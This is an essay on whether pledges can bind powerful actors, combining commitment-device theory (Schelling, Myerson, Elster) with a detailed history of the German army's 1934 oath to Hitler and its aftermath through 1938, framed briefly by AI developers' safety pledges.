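# The 1934 Oath to Hitler and the Promises of AI Developers: Can a Pledge Bind a Powerful Actor?

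## What makes a promise binding on someone powerful

On 2 August 1934, the German armed forces swore personal obedience to Adolf Hitler in an oath their own leaders had written. Those leaders reportedly meant it to bring Hitler closer to the army and distance him from the Nazi Party. But it bound only the soldiers who swore it, not Hitler.

People need a reason to rely on a promise from someone strong enough to break it. This problem is much older than the 1934 oath, and companies that build the most capable AI models have lately faced it with their public safety pledges, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, doubted that any law could bind a sovereign, because whoever can repeal a law can always escape it: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." The legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011), in *Parchment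 and Politics*, finds this argument compelling but far from decisive. Presidents and popular majorities have sometimes overridden constitutional limits in a crisis, but at other times something holds them to limits that get in their way.

### Binding oneself and binding others

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes breaking a promise later or makes breaking it impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) worked out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and described its core as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer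 $22,000, which is more than the buyer thinks it is worth. The seller can see this, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more.

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, describes two ways to make a promise binding. One is to remove the tempting option, as Hernán Cortés did when he sank the boats that could have carried the expedition away from Mexico. The other is to leave the option open but attach a penalty to it, like a dieter who authorizes the boss to dock 5% of the month's pay for each extra kilo. Importantly for political promises, Sánchez-Cuenca adds that a rule can never remove an option the way sinking the boats did, because people can override any rule if enough of them stop believing in it.

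Schelling also notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or to sign a contract with anyone it might harm, because others would have little reason to trust its promises. By the same reasoning, a ruler above the law lacks an ordinary debtor's ability to make a promise credible by being open to a lawsuit.

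All of this is self-binding, which means limiting one's own future choices. The standard example comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the song of the Sirens and survive, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he demands release. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where he took fairly seriously the idea that a society adopts a constitution to tie its own hands. Two decades later he had largely given this up. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change to his friend Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, who had remarked that people in politics never try to tie their own hands, only those of others. Elster calls the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the older view. Homer's story includes both kinds of binding, since Ulysses has himself tied up but also restricts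 the rowers by putting wax in their ears.

It can be hard to tell from a rule's wording whether its makers are binding themselves or other people. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a devout government that writes Sunday closing into the constitution. This makes the law hard to repeal, but the people who lose something are shopkeepers and later governments. A constitutional ban on subsidies to state-owned firms does restrain the government that passes it, because that government will probably want to grant such subsidies later. Some cases are mixed, since people often commit themselves in order to commit someone else. The German officers of 1934 seem to have tried to do this.

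Another weakness of the Ulysses story as a model for politics is that Ulysses was already captain of an obedient crew before he gave the order. The chapter *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* treats this as the analogy's main defect. Spinoza noticed the crew's importance centuries earlier, in a passage that *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) reprints at the head of its chapter on constitutions. He argued that the sailors obeyed Ulysses by refusing his later commands, and that a king's ministers likewise obey him fully when they refuse an order that breaks the fundamental laws. For that to work, the ministers must put the standing law above the king's latest wish, whereas an oath of obedience to the king in person would direct them to put his wish first.

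### When breaking a promise pays

Whether the crew will refuse is a question about other people's behaviour, and a ruler who is thinking of breaking a promise has to guess the answer. The basic condition is simple. Let *G* be what the ruler gains by breaking the promise, *p* the chance that an enforcer acts, and *L* the loss that enforcement would bring. (An enforcer is any person or body able to impose a cost when someone breaks a promise.) A ruler who only weighs gains against losses keeps the promise when

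*G* < *p* × *L*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a ruler would gain 10 by breaking a promise but lose 40 if others successfully resisted. If the chance of successful resistance is 40%, the expected loss is 16, which is more than 10, so the ruler keeps the promise. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is only 4, so the ruler breaks it. The tipping point is 25%. The wording of the promise and the punishment are the same in both cases.

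A severe punishment therefore does little to deter a ruler if nobody expects it to happen. At a 10% chance of resistance, the loss would have to exceed 100 to deter a ruler who stood to gain 10. A promise can also stop binding because the temptation grows, even if nobody's attitude changes. If the gain rises from 10 to 20, the 40% chance of resistance that used to be enough is no longer enough.

The condition is crude, because some people keep their word out of honour or habit, and others misjudge the odds. Deterrence depends on the ruler's own estimate of *p*, so resistance that the ruler does not expect, even if it would come, protects nobody until after the damage is done.

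People usually look to courts to enforce promises, but Levinson thinks this leaves the same problem of enforcement, and asks, in a phrase borrowed from Matthew Stephenson, why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". James Madison, one of the designers of the US Constitution, similarly feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. His remedy was to give power to officials whose own interests would lead them to defend the rules. Levinson thinks this is the right kind of answer but incomplete, because Madison never explained why the arrangements that gave those officials their power would be harder to overturn than the rights they were supposed to protect.

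### Why enforcers have to act together

The people who can hold a ruler to a promise are usually the officers, ministers and party bosses whose cooperation keeps the ruler in power. They face a coordination problem. An officer who resists alone will probably go to prison, but one who resists with all the others may well win, so each officer's best choice depends on what the rest will do. An expectation that others will resist, or that they will keep quiet, can therefore sustain itself, even when every officer privately thinks the ruler has broken the promise.

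The economist Roger Myerson (2008) modeled a leader's promise to supporters in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader needs captains to win power on an island and promises them an income afterwards. Between battles, the leader can collect the island's revenue without the captains' help and is tempted to stop paying them. No outside court can enforce the deal. The captains can only withdraw their support, and how effective this threat is depends on how they are organized.

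Myerson compares three arrangements under one leader. Under an absolute ruler, the captains have no contact with one another, so if one leaves because he wasn't paid, the others never learn why. In a weak court, the captains meet regularly, and if the ruler cheats one of them, they all refuse to fight when the next challenger arrives. In a strong court, the captains' loss of confidence brings the ruler down at once. The court doesn't need to hold a vote or even a discussion, because a captain's unexplained absence can be enough for the others to realize that something is wrong.

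In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 per unit of time, and a challenger arrives every five units on average. If rivals bring 30 captains each, the ruler has to promise each of 30 captains an income of 2.5 to match them, which takes 75 of the 90. Once in power and at peace, the ruler can get at most 108.6 in discounted future income by keeping a force and paying it what it requires. Paying nobody and keeping the full 90 until the next challenger wins is worth 360. A weak court therefore can't make the promise credible, and the captains can work this out beforehand, so none of them join. Under a strong court, a ruler who cheats falls immediately and gets nothing, so the same promise becomes believable.

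In Myerson's example, an absolute ruler cannot raise any credible force once rivals have more than about 12 captains. With a weak court, the limit is about 16, and with a strong court, about 38. Myerson concludes that a leader competing for power does better by setting up a body that can remove the leader. The model also implies that a ruler's promises are less credible when the ruler is more secure. Where challenges are rare, a weak court can support only a small force, because a ruler who seldom needs help has little to fear from losing it.

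A written rule can't enforce itself, but it can help by giving a leader's supporters a shared idea of what counts as a breach. Myerson suggests that a constitution restrains a leader when supporters would react to a violation as if the leader had cheated one of them. This protection may not extend to people the supporters regard as outsiders, because the leader can cheat outsiders without losing the supporters' trust.

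In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Carles Boix and Milan Svolik (2013) ask why some dictators set up institutions that might constrain them. They argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease "commitment and monitoring problems" between a dictator and the dictator's allies. Authoritarian government is secretive, and allies who sit on a council together are more likely to notice when the dictator goes back on a deal. But power-sharing succeeds, they argue, only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel, so a council that meets on schedule may not restrain the dictator. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, sets a stricter condition, arguing that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to mount a challenge.

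Officials can also enforce limits on a ruler without revolting. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that if administrators fear punishment for illegal acts once the ruler has gone, they carry out illegal orders slowly. The ruler may then prefer a lawful policy done well to an unlawful one done badly. Working slowly takes less courage than rebelling, but Dragu and Polborn find that administrators still face a coordination problem, and the same legal limits can hold or fail depending on what each official expects the others to do.

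Tyrants are a problem for Myerson's model. Myerson names Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who abused their own courtiers and kept them too suspicious of one another to act together. In the model, such regimes are exceptions in which the early supporters must have misjudged their leader. That may be right, but it is a large exception for anyone interested in dictators. The model is therefore a much better guide to what a sensible supporter should insist on than to what actual supporters will do.

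### Five questions to ask of a promise

The same five questions can be put to a general staff, a parliament or a company:

1. Whom does the promise bind?
2. To whom does the promisor owe it?
3. Who judges whether a breach has happened?
4. Who can punish a breach?
5. Who can rewrite the promise?

On one of Schelling's definitions, a promise is a commitment that the receiving party can enforce or release, so it matters who receives it. A lender can enforce a borrower's promise to repay or release the borrower from it. When a pledge is made to the public at large, there may be nobody who can do either.

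It can be hard to judge whether a promise has been broken. Schelling's example is a country that agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", which no one can measure. Vague limits cause trouble even between parties who are watching closely, because when it is time to punish a breach, both sides may prefer to find that nobody has quite crossed the line. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observes that a pledge of reputation also works only if outsiders can see both what was originally promised and what eventually happened.

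As for punishment, Schelling himself points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the house buyer's bet. An enforcer whom someone can pay, persuade or replace adds less to *p* than the terms of the deal suggest.

The power to rewrite a promise is the easiest to overlook, because a promisor who has it may never need to break the promise. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes a commitment to follow a rule from a commitment not to change it. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which aimed to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. The act exempted some crucial programmes. Such exemptions resemble an escape clause, a term in a promise that says when the promisor may set it aside. Congress could also change the schedule of cuts, and did so in 1987. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca sees a general trade-off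 here, because hurdles that would stop a later majority from repealing a rule also make the rule harder to pass.

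## The oath of August 1934 and what the generals wanted from it

In the summer of 1934 the German armed forces, called the Reichswehr until March 1935 and the Wehrmacht afterwards, were probably the only body still strong enough to remove Hitler. General Werner von Blomberg ran them as defence minister, with Walter von Reichenau as his chief political operator in the ministry. General Werner von Fritsch headed the army command because Paul von Hindenburg, the 86-year-old president and supreme commander, had insisted on him over Reichenau.

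Most senior officers had begun their careers under the Kaiser and felt personally loyal to him. According to Graml's *Die Wehrmacht im Dritten Reich* (1997), they served the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed the defeat of 1918, while constantly hoping that something else would soon replace it. They swore to its constitution and meant to keep their word. But Krausnick, in *Vorgeschichte und Beginn des militärischen Widerstandes gegen Hitler* (1954), calls this an oath of the understanding, and perhaps of resignation, rather than of the heart. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, they saw a chance of rearmament and an authoritarian state. Graml writes that they also thought they could deal with Hitler as equal allies.

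### The army's rival

The SA, the Nazi Party's mass militia, wanted to become the people's army of the new Germany. Its leader, Ernst Röhm, had a large personal following and had shown that he could act independently of Hitler. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the Reichswehr to 100,000 men, far fewer than the SA had, so the professional soldiers had good reason to fear that the SA would absorb them.

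On 28 February 1934, five months before the army swore obedience to him, Hitler spoke to senior officers and SA leaders at the defence ministry in Berlin. He sided with the professional soldiers, promising that the Reichswehr would remain the nation's only bearer of arms, and implored the SA men not to make difficulties for him at such a critical time. Blomberg and Röhm then signed an agreement, prepared beforehand, that made the Reichswehr responsible for all essential military tasks.

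Röhm seems not to have accepted the outcome. The same day, he reportedly called Hitler a "ridiculous corporal" and told his followers that they would manage without Hitler if necessary. Viktor Lutze, an opponent of Röhm in the SA, reported this to Hitler, who decided to let the situation develop.

In Krausnick's explanation of the delay, Hitler wanted to strike the SA first, at a time of his own choosing and mainly with his own forces. If he had waited for the SA to revolt and put the revolt down with the army's help, his own party might have seen him as the army's man, and he might have come to depend on the army politically. In the meantime he did nothing to stop the SA from acquiring weapons, which kept the officers frightened. Krausnick infers all this from Hitler's conduct. If he is right, Hitler spent the spring of 1934 avoiding the dependence on the army that the generals supposedly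 hoped to create with the oath in August.

Blomberg made concessions in advance. In February he put the Nazi emblem on military uniforms, saying this would give Hitler moral support against the SA. In April he ordered that the troops' regular political instruction cover the "guiding ideas of the National Socialist state". He and Reichenau kept complaining to Hitler about the SA, but they left the decision on whether and when to move against it entirely to him.

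Advisers to the vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, hoped that an SA revolt would lead Hindenburg to declare a state of emergency and put the army temporarily in charge. They approached three generals, Erwin von Witzleben, Fedor von Bock and Gerd von Rundstedt, who were apparently willing to take part. The plan depended on the SA revolting first, which never happened.

### The killings of 30 June

Over two days from 30 June 1934, the SS, the party's other uniformed force, murdered Röhm, other SA leaders, and a number of conservatives and old enemies of Hitler who had nothing to do with the SA. Graml judges that Hitler could not have done this without the army's logistical support. The dead included two generals, Ferdinand von Bredow and Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher. The killers also shot Schleicher's wife. Blomberg had agreed to Schleicher's arrest, and Reichenau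 drafted the announcement that Schleicher had died resisting arrest.

Several commanders, including Witzleben and Rundstedt, asked for a court-martial inquiry. Blomberg said this was impossible, and they dropped the matter. Fritsch told Papen that he could not have acted without an order from Blomberg or Hindenburg. When a Pomeranian landowner pressed Bock to do something, Bock replied that if he turned against Hitler, his own soldiers would shoot him first. Graml doubts that this was quite true so soon after the killings, but Bock's belief in it kept him from acting.

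Lower-ranking officers often did not know what had happened. Helmuth Stieff, a critical officer, wrote in a letter of 19 July that he had a very reliable account of the suicide of Erich Klausener, a Catholic leader. In fact an SS man had murdered Klausener and faked the suicide on orders. These officers were in much the same position as the captains of Myerson's absolute ruler, who never learn why one of them has disappeared.

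Blomberg spoke to the senior commanders on 5 July. He approved of the killings, including those of people outside the SA, and said that Hitler had acted partly in the army's interest. He told them that the army now had a duty to thank Hitler with even greater loyalty and devotion, if that was possible. Some of his listeners took offence. One witness reported that General Fleck, a district commander, said that until then ministers had not been in the habit of lying to the Reichswehr's senior leaders.

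Hitler had now killed two generals and seen how the others responded. A month before any of them swore to obey him, he already had good reason to put the chance of their resisting him, as used in the enforcement condition, very low.

### The law of 1 August and the oath of 2 August

By the evening of 1 August, Hindenburg's doctors gave him at most 24 hours to live. Hitler met his cabinet at half past nine. According to the minutes, in the Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr*, the ministers approved a law that would merge the presidency with the chancellorship when Hindenburg died. Hitler said he wanted the people to confirm it, and the interior minister suggested a vote on 19 August. Blomberg then said he intended to have the soldiers swear an oath to "the Führer and Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler" as soon as Hindenburg died. The minutes record no reply from Hitler,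 and the meeting went on to discuss flags and mourning.

The legal basis for the merger was weak. The Enabling Act of March 1933 allowed the cabinet to make laws by itself but expressly left the president's rights untouched. The government relied instead on a single sentence in a January 1934 law on relations between the Reich and the German states, which said that the government could make new constitutional law. Hindenburg had signed that law. Krausnick sees little in its title or other provisions to suggest that it was openly aimed at the presidency.

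The president was also the only person who could lawfully dismiss a chancellor. On the same evening, Blomberg joined the other ministers present in signing the law that merged the two offices and announced that the army would swear an oath to Hitler personally. This makes it harder to argue that Blomberg was trying to restrain Hitler, because an independent president would have been far more useful for that than an oath. In Blomberg's defence, many officers feared a gap at the top of the state so soon after the June killings. Even some whose confidence in the leadership was badly shaken accepted the merger as a political necessity.

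Hindenburg died on 2 August, and Blomberg ordered the swearing-in at once. Reichenau dictated the new oath to an officer in his department, Major Hermann Foertsch. A law of December 1933 prescribed a different oath, and Blomberg's only authority for overriding it was a minister's power to issue orders. Krausnick calls Blomberg's haste wholly unexplained and the result practically a coup d'état.

Few of the people taking the oath can have seen it that way. In the lecture *Führereid und Attentat*, the German colonel Kleyser (2004) quotes Peter Sauerbruch, a former cavalry lieutenant who later joined the resistance. Under the constitution, the head of the supreme court should have stood in for the president until an election, but Sauerbruch recalled that he had certainly not thought about that at the time. He and his comrades trusted their superiors, and it would never have occurred to them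 that anyone could ask them to do something illegal.

### Three oaths compared

German soldiers had three different oaths in fifteen years.

| | August 1919 | December 1933 | August 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn to | The constitution and its institutions, including the office of president | "My people and fatherland" | "The Führer of the German Reich and People, Adolf Hitler" |
| What the soldier owes | Loyalty | Loyal and honest service at all times | "Unconditional obedience" |
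| What the recipient owes in return | Nothing in the oath, though the constitution limits the president's powers | Nothing | Nothing |

In both the 1933 and 1934 versions, soldiers swear by God and declare themselves ready, as brave soldiers, to stake their lives on the oath at any time. Some printings of the 1933 text say "brave and obedient", so obedience itself was not new in 1934. The 1934 version added that soldiers owed it to a named man, and owed it unconditionally.

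None of the three oaths places a duty on its recipient, but this mattered less before 1934. The constitution limited what a president could legally do. A people and a fatherland cannot give orders, so a soldier who doubted an order could at least ask whether it served them. From August 1934 soldiers swore the oath to the man who gave the orders, and the text put no law or purpose above his wishes.

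The oath did mention God, and Krausnick takes seriously the argument that a soldier with firm Christian beliefs could make from this, that an oath sworn by God cannot oblige anyone to offend God. But he doubts that many officers still had the faith to rely on that argument, and he thinks the religious form mainly gave Hitler a hold over the most conscientious. The old army's oath had referred to its Articles of War, which set out a soldier's duties. Hindenburg had issued a modern list in February 1934, which included a God-fearing way of life. The new oath did not refer to this list, so soldiers were promising obedience without knowing what Hitler might later demand.

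Kleyser notes that the oath also omitted *Treue*, meaning loyalty or fidelity, which almost all earlier German military oaths had promised. In the older tradition this loyalty was mutual: the follower owed service and the lord owed protection. A character in Theodor Fontane's novel *Vor dem Sturm* (1878) argues that a head of state who breaks his own oath, through madness, crime or any other cause, releases the subject from his. Such a tradition amounts to an unwritten escape clause. In Kleyser's view, leaving out *Treue* removed the moral foundation of the duty to obey. This seems right as a moral point, but it is hard to believe that including the word would have restrained Hitler, since someone would still have had to decide that he had been disloyal and then act on it.

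Officers close to the ministry still described the oath as mutual. In a semi-official book of 1935, Foertsch, who had taken down Reichenau's dictation, praised a form of oath with "no reservations, no way out" and called it an assurance of unlimited mutual trust. The oath's text was as unconditional as he said, but the mutual trust was a hope about Hitler.

### When the oath became law

Sources disagree about when the oath gained legal force. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths* gives July 1935 and refers to the "1935 'Führer Oath'". The editorial notes to the cabinet minutes give 20 August 1934, citing a law on the swearing-in of officials and soldiers on page 785 of that year's official gazette.

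The earlier date is correct. *Vereidigung der öffentlichen Beamten* (1934), a circular to public authorities in the state of Baden, already quotes the new law from the gazette and instructs them to swear in their officials without delay. It is printed directly below an order dated 22 August 1934. A separate page from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum also dates the civil officials' new oath to 20 August 1934. The July 1935 date may come from a later amendment. The 1934 text calls Hitler *Oberbefehlshaber* (commander-in-chief) of the Wehrmacht, while other versions use the grander *Oberster Befehlshaber* (supreme commander), which suggests a revision.

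For eighteen days, then, the soldiers had sworn one oath while the law still prescribed another. Under the new law, civil officials also swore loyalty and obedience to Hitler, but unlike the soldiers, they promised to observe the laws and carry out their duties conscientiously. As the museum notes, that wording at least gave the appearance that law and duty limited Hitler's authority.

### What Hitler promised in return

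On 20 August, the day of the oath law and the day after the public vote, Hitler wrote to Blomberg to thank him and the Wehrmacht for their "oath of loyalty", although the text of the oath did not mention loyalty.

Hitler also wrote in the letter that, just as the officers and soldiers had bound themselves to the new state in his person, he would always regard it as his "most sacred duty" to defend the "existence and inviolability" of the Wehrmacht. He would also establish it as the "sole bearer of arms in the nation". Krausnick says that such assurances amounted to a counter-oath. They are the closest Hitler came to promising the army something in return for its obedience.

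The exchange was very unequal. Hitler made his promise after the soldiers had sworn, when they had nothing left to withhold. The main part of it repeated what he had told the same officers on 28 February, that they alone would bear arms. The soldiers' duty became law on the day of Hitler's letter, but his own duty appeared only in the letter. It did not say who would decide whether he had kept his word, or what would happen if he had not.

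"Inviolability" could mean almost anything, but the part of the promise about arms was specific, since anyone could see whether a second force in Germany carried military weapons. Hitler had already undermined that part when he made the promise. On 30 June he had decided to set up an armed SS regiment alongside the army, and within days Blomberg had agreed to let the SS have weapons for a whole division.

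### Whose idea it was

After the war, many generals said that the oath had been Hitler's idea. That version still circulates. *The Reichswehr Swears an Oath of Allegiance to Adolf Hitler*, in German History in Documents and Images, for example, states that Hitler had the armed forces swear to him because he needed absolute control of them. But according to a photograph caption elsewhere in the same collection, Blomberg gave the order.

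The cabinet minutes support the caption. They were written at the time, before anyone needed an excuse, and they record Blomberg announcing the oath as his own intention. Graml says that Blomberg introduced it "unasked", and the Holocaust Museum likewise credits the military leadership. The museum adds that Hitler was surprised, but he can't have been surprised by the ceremony on 2 August, because he was in the room when Blomberg announced it the night before.

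He may have known earlier. Krausnick says in a footnote that Blomberg and Reichenau had "undoubtedly" agreed the measure and its wording with Hitler beforehand, but he cites no document for this. Heinrich von Vietinghoff, who had led a department in the ministry in 1934, was convinced that Reichenau had meant to take the officers by surprise and had probably arranged this with Hitler. Vietinghoff knew the people involved, but he gave his account in 1951 and appears to have deduced this rather than witnessed it.

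The minutes cannot settle the matter, since two men with a private arrangement could still have let one of them announce it as his own plan. They show only that Hitler knew there would be an oath to him. They do not contain the phrase "unconditional obedience", and Reichenau dictated the final wording the next day. It seems clear that Blomberg and Reichenau produced the oath, and that Hitler knew it was coming and allowed it. If he agreed to it in advance, he presumably saw nothing in it that would restrict him.

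Two generals devised the oath, and most of the others found out about it when they had to take it. Ludwig Beck, a senior member of the army command, later called that day the blackest of his life and said he had felt ambushed. He never got rid of the thought that he should perhaps have refused to swear. It is therefore a little misleading to ask what "the generals" wanted from the oath.

### Was it meant to tie Hitler to the army?

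In the best-known account of the motive, the historian Ian Kershaw writes in his biography of Hitler that Blomberg and Reichenau wanted to create a personal bond between Hitler and the armed forces that would draw him towards the army and away from the party. Krausnick had suggested a similar motive more tentatively in 1954, writing that the two men may have thought that binding the army to Hitler would also bind Hitler to the army, as under the monarchy.

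Blomberg admitted years later that he had not thought through the full implications of the oath. This is weak evidence that he had a plan which went wrong, though people sometimes cite it as such, because he could just as easily have failed to think through an act of enthusiasm. The admission was also convenient, since carelessness is a much lighter charge than devotion to Hitler.

Heinz Guderian, a loyal and politically unreflective officer, wrote to his wife the day before he took the oath. He called it momentous and asked God to grant that both sides would keep it with the same loyalty. The often-quoted letter shows that an officer could think of the oath as committing both sides. But Guderian published the letter himself, in his 1951 memoirs, and he was expressing a wish about Hitler's behaviour, which tells us little about why Blomberg had acted.

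Stieff's letters are better evidence. When the news of Hindenburg's death arrived, he wrote that the more closely the army bound itself to Hitler, the more Hitler would rely on it, and he said he was convinced of the purity of Hitler's character. By 12 August he was less sure. He approved of the immediate swearing-in only because he was clinging to a "straw of hope" that it would create a binding counterweight to the "madness of one-party rule". He was still troubled that the oath no longer mentioned "people and fatherland", and he admitted that his hope might be self-deception. Because the letters date from August 1934, they cannot be dismissed as a post-war excuse, and they show that at least one officer, who had no part in writing the oath, hoped at the time that it would bind Hitler.

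Surviving statements from the time suggest that Blomberg and Reichenau, who wrote the oath, wanted to support Hitler. Reichenau told commanders in February 1933 that the rotten parts of the state had to fall, that only terror could bring this about, and that troops should not help anyone who fled to them. In June 1933, Blomberg said it would be fortunate if the Nazi movement soon achieved the total control it was seeking. On 5 July 1934, four weeks before the oath, he told the commanders that they owed Hitler greater devotion in return for the killings. Graml treats the oath as the natural next step in this support. Blomberg's statements make it hard to believe that his main worry was how to restrain Hitler.

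The form of the oath also fits badly with a plan to separate Hitler from the party. About a million Nazi Party officials had already sworn a personal oath to him on 25 February 1934. The accompanying speech, which the German Propaganda Archive reprints in English, told each of them to be a "heartfelt follower of the Führer above all else". In practice, the August oath gave Hitler the same personal pledge from the army that he already had from his party, though officers could think of it as a return to the days of the Kaiser.

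Kleyser offers an intermediate reading. He suggests that the oath was probably what the army gave in exchange for its position as sole bearer of arms after the fall of the SA, though the officers did not see it that way. If so, the exchange took place without bargaining. Officers who knew they were giving something in return could have asked for terms, and there is no sign that Blomberg asked for any.

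The Holocaust Museum thinks that the generals wanted some control over how the military would fit into the Nazi state, and also wanted to curry favour with Hitler. The two aims were connected. The officers had just shown that they would not resist Hitler, so they could no longer influence him by threatening to, and had to rely almost entirely on his goodwill. Blomberg may well have hoped that Hitler would trust the army most if it gave him everything. But this would have bound Hitler only through his gratitude. The oath was not a commitment device for him, because it added no penalty for breaking faith with the army.

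The reliability of the later testimony depends partly on what each witness stood to gain. Gerhard von Schwerin, a general who had belonged to the resistance, said in the early 1950s that most generals had made an issue of the oath only after the war, to excuse their failure to act. The claim that Hitler had forced the oath on them served the same purpose, and the minutes contradict it. A story about a failed plan to restrain Hitler would also have made the planners look better. Beck's regret is more credible because he died in July 1944, after the failed attempt to overthrow Hitler, and had no post-war reputation to protect, but we have his words only second-hand.

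On present evidence, Blomberg and Reichenau most likely acted out of gratitude and ambition for the army's place in the new state, with some expectation that Hitler would repay them. No document from 1934 shows either man describing the oath as a way to limit Hitler. Hitler soon treated the oath as something he could pass on to a successor. On 19 December 1934 he signed an order naming Hermann Göring as that successor. It directed Göring to have the Wehrmacht, the SA and the SS swear a personal oath to him immediately after Hitler's death.

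## What the oath did to the army and to Hitler, 1934 to 1945

In the summer of 1934 the London *Evening Standard* predicted that Germany's generals would swear an oath to their new president, but that he would have to obey them because he had no other power to depend on. An old regimental comrade sent Ludwig Beck a translation, with cuttings from other English papers that took a similar view. Krausnick, who quotes the article from Beck's papers, thinks such foreign observers overestimated the army's strength, as the officers themselves did.

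The prediction assumed that Hitler would have no other armed force. He was already building one.

### The promise that only the army would bear arms

Hitler began to undermine the army's promised monopoly of arms before the soldiers swore their oath, with the armed SS regiment of 30 June 1934 and the weapons that Blomberg conceded soon afterwards. On 20 July the party newspaper, the Voelkischer Beobachter, announced in *The Fuehrer elevates the SS to standing of Independent Organization* (1934) that the SS was now an independent organization. A week later New Zealand's Otago Daily Times reported in *German Nazi Guards* (1934) that the SS leader, Heinrich Himmler, would answer directly to Hitler.

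Fritsch wanted to abolish the armed SS, but Himmler and Hitler resisted, so he settled for trying to stop it from growing. On 9 October Blomberg told the senior commanders that the army had obtained limits on the SS, which would have three infantry regiments, no artillery and no further increase. Himmler would command the regiments in peacetime and the army would take them over in war. In February 1935 Hitler put similar terms into a written order, which added that the regiments must not be combined into a division and that the army could inspect them.

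Fritsch was uneasy about the compromise. According to notes from his briefing to commanders on 12 January 1935, he said that the SS wanted artillery, could not have it for now, and "naturally wants more". He said there would be further struggles, but that nobody needed to doubt the army's final victory.

By 1938 Fritsch sounded much less confident. In an account of his time in command, written on 1 February that year, he complained that the armed SS was "continually being expanded" and called it "the living proof of mistrust towards the Army and its leadership". Its men rarely saluted army officers, and almost every senior officer felt that the SS was spying on him. On 17 August 1938 Hitler formally established the armed SS as a separate force alongside the Wehrmacht, at his exclusive disposal. Krausnick treats this decree as completing Hitler's breach of his word.

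The force, known during the war as the Waffen-SS, had almost 600,000 men by the middle of 1944, about six times as many as the Treaty of Versailles had allowed the German army. The army had lost its monopoly, although the Waffen-SS remained a small part of the German armed forces and never replaced the army as Röhm had wanted the SA to.

The army's leaders argued about artillery and the number of regiments, so they never had to decide whether to fight for the whole monopoly at once. Each compromise gave them something to defend. A limit of three regiments probably felt like a success in October 1934, although Hitler had promised them eight months earlier that there would be none.

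### Reassurance in place of guarantees

Captain Conrad Patzig, the head of military intelligence, lost his post at the end of 1934 because the party objected to him. In his farewell interview with the minister, Blomberg, he warned that Blomberg still had the authority to intervene against the SS but in half a year it would be too late. Patzig called the SS a collection of uprooted men and criminals. Blomberg interrupted to say that it was an organization of the Führer, and ended the conversation by saying the future would show who was right.

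By then the SS was accusing the army of planning a coup, and army districts were reporting that the SS was about to strike. Hitler called the party and military leaders to the State Opera in Berlin on 3 January 1935 and told them that his trust in the army was unshakeable. One admiral remembered him saying that if somebody brought him written proof against a general, he would tear it up.

The speech left many of its listeners feeling more obliged to Hitler than before, although he had given the army no new right and had not removed the SS. One general who heard it told his own officers that no man of honour could disappoint such trust. According to Foertsch, the officer who had taken down the oath in August, Hitler also praised the army for keeping its oath to the republic, since an army that had broken faith then might break faith with him too.

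On 12 January Fritsch told the commanders that the new oath created a relationship with Hitler like the one with the Kaiser. Soldiers therefore must not disparage Hitler himself, he said, and every soldier had to stand protectively in front of him. At the same meeting Blomberg told the commanders to allow no political discussion clubs among the troops. He had heard talk of a state of emergency and a dictatorship. He asked whom it could be directed against, and said it would be absurd if the target were the Führer.

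Krausnick infers from Blomberg's warnings that a good many senior officers must still have been critical five months after the oath, and that a different leadership could have made use of these officers. Hitler had also summoned the country's leaders at two days' notice to calm the army down, which suggests that he did not yet regard its discontent as harmless.

### The fall of Blomberg and Fritsch

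In January 1938 Blomberg married a woman whom the police then identified as a former prostitute, and the scandal forced him to resign. Krausnick thinks the scandal surprised Hitler, but within a night of hearing about it, Hitler had decided to remove Fritsch as well. Both men had objected when Hitler set out his plans for war in November 1937, though Krausnick doubts that this led directly to their dismissal. He puts more weight on Hitler's long-standing suspicion of the army's conservative leadership.

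The Gestapo, the secret police, had an old file accusing Fritsch of homosexuality, which was then a crime. Hitler confronted him in the Reich Chancellery with the accuser, a professional blackmailer, and refused to accept Fritsch's word of honour. Investigators found that the story concerned a cavalry captain named Frisch, but Hitler said this did not satisfy him. A military court acquitted Fritsch in March, but by then Hitler had given his job to General Walther von Brauchitsch.

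On 4 February Hitler took direct command of the Wehrmacht and set up a new high command under the compliant Wilhelm Keitel to pass on his orders. When he told the senior generals about the accusations, he left them little doubt that Fritsch was guilty, and he forbade them to discuss the matter.

At least one of Hitler's ministers had worried that the army might react. Fritz Wiedemann, one of Hitler's adjutants, testified after the war that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had told him, "If twelve generals resign tomorrow, we're finished." This recollection may be exaggerated. If it is roughly right, the regime's leaders saw more power in a joint resignation than the generals did.

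No such resignation came. At the start of February, Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig who was trying to organize resistance, approached General Wilhelm List and his chief of staff, Friedrich Olbricht. The two officers had never heard of a Fritsch case and were sure that officers in the other military districts hadn't either. They also doubted that the troops or the public would turn against Hitler. Göring controlled the air force, and the head of the navy saw the affair as the army's business.

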